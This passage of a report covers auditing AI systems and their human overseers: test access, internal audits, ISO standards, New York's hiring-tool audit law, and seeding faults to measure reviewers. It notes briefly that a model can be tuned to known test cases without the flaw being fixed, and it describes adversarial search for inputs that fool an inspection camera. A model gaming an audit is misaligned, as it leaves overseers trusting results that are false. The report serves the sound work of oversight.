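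In a made-up example of how this could happen, factory managers who assign workers by hand make 50 mistakes per 1,000 assignments, such as sending someone to a station they aren't certified for. A new program makes 100. The factory wouldn't buy it to work alone, but the vendor promises that a reviewer will catch 80% of its errors. If she does, and also wrongly overrides 1% of the correct assignments, the factory can expect 29 mistakes. If she catches only 40% of the errors, it can expect 69, which is more than the managers made by hand, and the requirement for a reviewer will have made a bad purchase look safe.

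Defenders of oversight rules can reply that without such rules, many companies would use the same program with no reviewer. A legal duty requires a company to name a reviewer, train her and give her authority, and she can cite it if a manager tells her to stop overriding the program. Besides oversight, the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to make their systems accurate enough for their purpose.

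This reply is convincing when a company would have used the system anyway, but not when having a reviewer persuaded the company to buy it. No study in the factory or employment literature discussed here compares companies' decisions with and without such a rule, so it is hard to know which case is more common. The reply also depends on enforcement. If a regulator accepts a name on an organisation chart, the factory can comply without learning that its reviewer catches only 40% of errors.

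Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the plan for human oversight, and the public would have to approve. In a private German factory, the works council can play a role similar to the public's. It could refuse to agree to the rota software until the factory had run a trial and counted how many mistakes the human reviewer caught.

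## What audits can establish

A works council that asks for a trial also needs a way to check the factory's count of caught mistakes. It could call for an audit, but audits differ in what they examine. An auditor might test a model's outputs, look into how the provider built it, or review how the company manages its AI. Knowing that a system passed an audit is therefore of little use without knowing what the auditor examined.

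### Outputs, development and management

| What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Permission to run test cases, or records of past outputs, plus the correct answers | How often the model is wrong on cases like those tested | Rare failures, new conditions, causes |
| The model's development | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, the developers | Whether the data and methods suit the job, and where a fault may have come from | How well the model works in this factory |
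| The company's management | Policies, records, staff | Whether the company has procedures for AI risks and follows them | Whether a particular model is accurate |

Suppose an auditor shows the inspection camera 1,000 circuit boards, 200 of them with known defects, and the network flags 186 of the 200. She can conclude that it catches about 93% of such defects (95% confidence interval, 89% to 96%). She can't tell why it missed the other 14, or how well it would do on a blue board. If the provider gives her access to its files, she may find that every training photograph showed a green board, which is a good reason to test some blue ones. At the factory, she may then learn something she couldn't have learned by testing the camera, which is that nobody has the job of telling the provider when the board colour changes.

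### Testing a model from outside

An auditor with black-box access can only feed a model inputs and look at its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more. White-box access lets them see the model's internal numbers and retrain it. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

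A main argument for white-box access is that a model has far too many possible inputs to try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose a certain glare makes an inspection camera pass defective circuit boards, and it occurs on one board in 5,000. A random test of 1,000 boards has an 82% chance of including no board with the glare. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small change to a photograph of a defective board would raise its score fastest, and repeat this until the board passes. If the changes add up to a bright patch in one corner, she has found the glare problem without needing a test board that has it.

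Black-box tests can also mislead. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor can't examine parts of the system separately, so she may not notice that a filter is hiding a bad model's worst outputs. When she finds a failure, she has little information to help the developer fix it.

Most of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite comes from language models and image networks, not factory systems, and they concede that methods for interpreting a network's internals are still imperfect. A white-box search may also produce a pattern of pixels that would never appear on a real board. For a camera that sees one product under one lamp, a large black-box test on well-chosen boards may provide most of the information the factory needs. The argument for white-box access is stronger for a chat assistant that operators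 can ask anything.

Suppliers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without copying the model, or develop tests on a mock version and submit them to run on the real one. Auditors can also work on the supplier's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under contracts that penalise disclosure. Casper and colleagues admit that remote access is hard to design, because some seemingly harmless calculations could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. But suppliers already trust their employees with the same secrets, and employees sometimes leave for competitors.

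*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because it protects trade secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that such access can be too little for a rigorous audit. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had. A factory could require this disclosure in any audit report a provider shows it, with almost no effort.

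### Internal audits before release

A company's own staff can usually see the data and code without negotiating for access, and they can examine a system before anyone uses it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), written by a team mostly from Google, sets out a five-stage method for such internal audits.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. For the camera, that includes customers who receive a faulty board and inspectors who take the blame for it.
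2. **Mapping.** They work out who builds and uses the system, interview them, and list the ways it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as a description of the training photographs and a record of earlier tests. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that seem most likely or most harmful.
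5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with what the company said it would accept, and agree on repairs or advise against release.

It helps if a company decides what counts as failure before it sees an audit's results. If it has already said that missing more than 5% of defects is unacceptable, it will find it harder to call a 7% miss rate a success.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the internal audit method with hypothetical cases, which don't show that it prevents harm. Internal auditors have better access than outsiders, but they have more to lose by reporting bad news because they depend on the company for their jobs. A director who wants to launch next week can overrule them, and the public may never see what they find.

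### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its performance, run internal audits and correct problems. ISO doesn't issue certificates itself, so a company that wants one hires a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and check samples of records.

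The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of any model. If the certified circuit-board factory's camera missed a third of all defects, an auditor would check whether the factory had set a target, measured the misses and acted on them. If it had, the factory could keep its certificate while the camera still performed badly. A buyer should also read the certificate's stated scope, because it may cover the head office's software team and not the plant.

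This kind of audit can still find problems that a test of the model can't. It could reveal that nobody reads the inspectors' reports of false alarms, or that the person named as overseer has left the company. At Knight Capital, an auditor might have asked who was supposed to read the warning emails. But Knight's own compliance review missed the problem, so an auditor has to check that a procedure exists and also follow a few real cases from alarm to response.

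ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies, for instance on what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against it. A certifier can sell certificates without accreditation, so a company relying on a supplier's certificate should check whether the issuer is accredited, and by whom.

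### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023, so it is possible to see how companies respond to such a law. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

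The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose applicants at random would tend to score close to 1.

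Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these audits in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings, as a determined applicant might. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some employers had posted the same report as their software vendor, so only 13 of the 18 reports were different. At the time, 267 of the employers had jobs open in New York, and 14 of those had posted an audit.

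The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its recruiters' work. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one it doesn't cover. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

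The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. An employer has a reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help someone sue for discrimination, and the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day may seem small by comparison.

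In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is low.

Missing data make even the good ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out. In a hypothetical example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45/140 and the ratio 0.64. If it selected them all, the rate would be 85/140 and the ratio 1.21. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such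 bounds for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they consider this extreme case unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share would fall to 28%.

Some audits contained almost no information about the employer that posted them. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated the tool's scores with a random-number function, so the audit could not show how the tool scored applicants.

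The city has done little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

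### Audit laws in Illinois and California

An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that its heavier duties, including the audits, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The audit requirement therefore applies to a handful of very large AI companies, and not to a factory that buys a camera system or uses a large company's chat assistant.

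According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published plan for preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping to cause mass casualties. A developer with a vague plan could therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding plan, unless regulators or the public object. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the law will affect ordinary businesses indirectly, through new documents from developers and changes to their contracts. Those documents may help a factory choose a supplier, but they won't show how well the factory's inspectors catch errors.

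California's approach is voluntary. The law SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models, according to a California State Senate press release. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A manufacturer could use the registry to find an auditor, but neither law, as described, requires it to hire one.

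### Auditing the overseer

None of these laws requires anyone to measure how well a human overseer catches a system's errors. A company can measure this itself if it logs overrides and can find out which decisions were right.

An auditor can find some problems from the log alone. Suppose earlier tests show that the network is wrong on 2.5% of boards, and an inspector has reviewed 4,000 boards without a single override. She should have seen about 100 errors, so she is probably approving whatever the network recommends. A sudden drop in overrides after the factory raises its quota would also deserve attention.

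An auditor can estimate how many errors an inspector catches by retesting a sample of the boards. Suppose the log covers 10,000 outputs, and the inspector overrode 300 and accepted 9,700. The auditor tests all 300 overridden boards electrically and finds that 200 overrides were correct and 100 were mistakes. She then tests 970 of the accepted boards, chosen at random, and finds 5 errors, which suggests about 50 among all 9,700. The network therefore made about 250 errors, and the inspector caught 200 of them, or about 80%. The inspector also wrongly overrode 100 of about 9,750 correct outputs, or about 1%. Overall, the inspector's review reduced the number of errors from about 250 to about 150.

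The estimate of 80% is rough because it depends on only five missed errors. The true figure could plausibly be from 63% to 93%. Testing more of the accepted boards would narrow the range, but this gets expensive when missed errors are rare.

Inserting faults deliberately is quicker. A factory that already uses boards with deliberate faults for practice can use others as a test. In airport security, software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

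Suppose the auditor slips 29 defective boards with falsely high scores into an inspector's work, and she catches them all. If she normally missed 10% of such faults, her chance of catching all 29 would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

This is less than 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the inspector misses fewer than 10% of such faults. The auditor would need many more tests to support a stricter claim.

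| Claim at 95% confidence | Faults needed if she misses none | Faults needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| She misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| She misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| She misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |

The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and that the auditor chose them at random from the kinds she wants to draw a conclusion about. Twenty-nine boards with the same missing capacitor are closer to one test than to 29. The auditor also has to set the number of faults in advance, because an inspector who keeps taking the test will eventually pass by luck. And if she spreads the 29 faults across a team, the result measures the team's average and could hide one careless member.

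The inspector must also work as she normally does. If she can recognise the inserted boards, or they arrive so often that she becomes more alert, the test will overstate her usual performance. Inserting one board per shift would keep them rare, but the test would take about six weeks of working days. Staff can know that tests take place without knowing when. In Germany, the works council would probably have to agree to the tests.

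Catching all 29 faults does not by itself show good oversight, because an inspector who rejected every board would catch them too. The auditor also has to count the good boards the inspector rejects. Missing one fault doesn't show that an inspector is poor, since someone who misses only 2% of faults has a 44% chance of missing at least one of the 29.

A chemical plant can't safely feed false readings to an operator running a real reactor, so it would have to test her in a simulator, where she may be more alert than on a real night shift. In hiring, nobody knows the right decision for most applicants, but an auditor can still insert applications on which the software has made an indisputable error, such as failing to read a welding certificate.

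### Who checks the checkers

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues that institutions should plan for overseers who are incompetent or have bad incentives. He distinguishes people who influence a decision as it is made, such as inspectors, from those who review it afterwards, such as auditors or appeals panels, and both need checking. His proposals are mainly for public bodies and respond to a draft of the AI Act, but most of them would make sense in a company.

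Laux wants organisations to justify their oversight with evidence that overseers perform well, and to publish the results, at least in the public sector. Inserting faults for overseers to find is one way to get this evidence. He also wants people affected by a decision to be able to appeal it. He suggests having groups make some decisions, because one person's bias or bad motive may then matter less, but warns that groups can also amplify their members' errors. Two inspectors who each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but they may miss many of the same faults if both trust the same score.

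The most obvious bad incentive for auditors is money. The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor in New York declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which it had declared a failure. But clients may have kept failures to themselves, so readers can't tell from the published audits whether the auditor was lenient.

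Laux suggests rotating auditors so that none depends too heavily on one client, though he acknowledges that each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. He also thinks competition between oversight providers could help. That seems right if clients want the most competent auditor, but a company that only wants a certificate may choose the most lenient one, and competition would then make audits worse.

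The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

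A company could copy much of this without a new law. The works council could choose the auditor, the factory could pay a fixed fee before the work starts, and someone else could retest a random sample of the boards the auditor examined.
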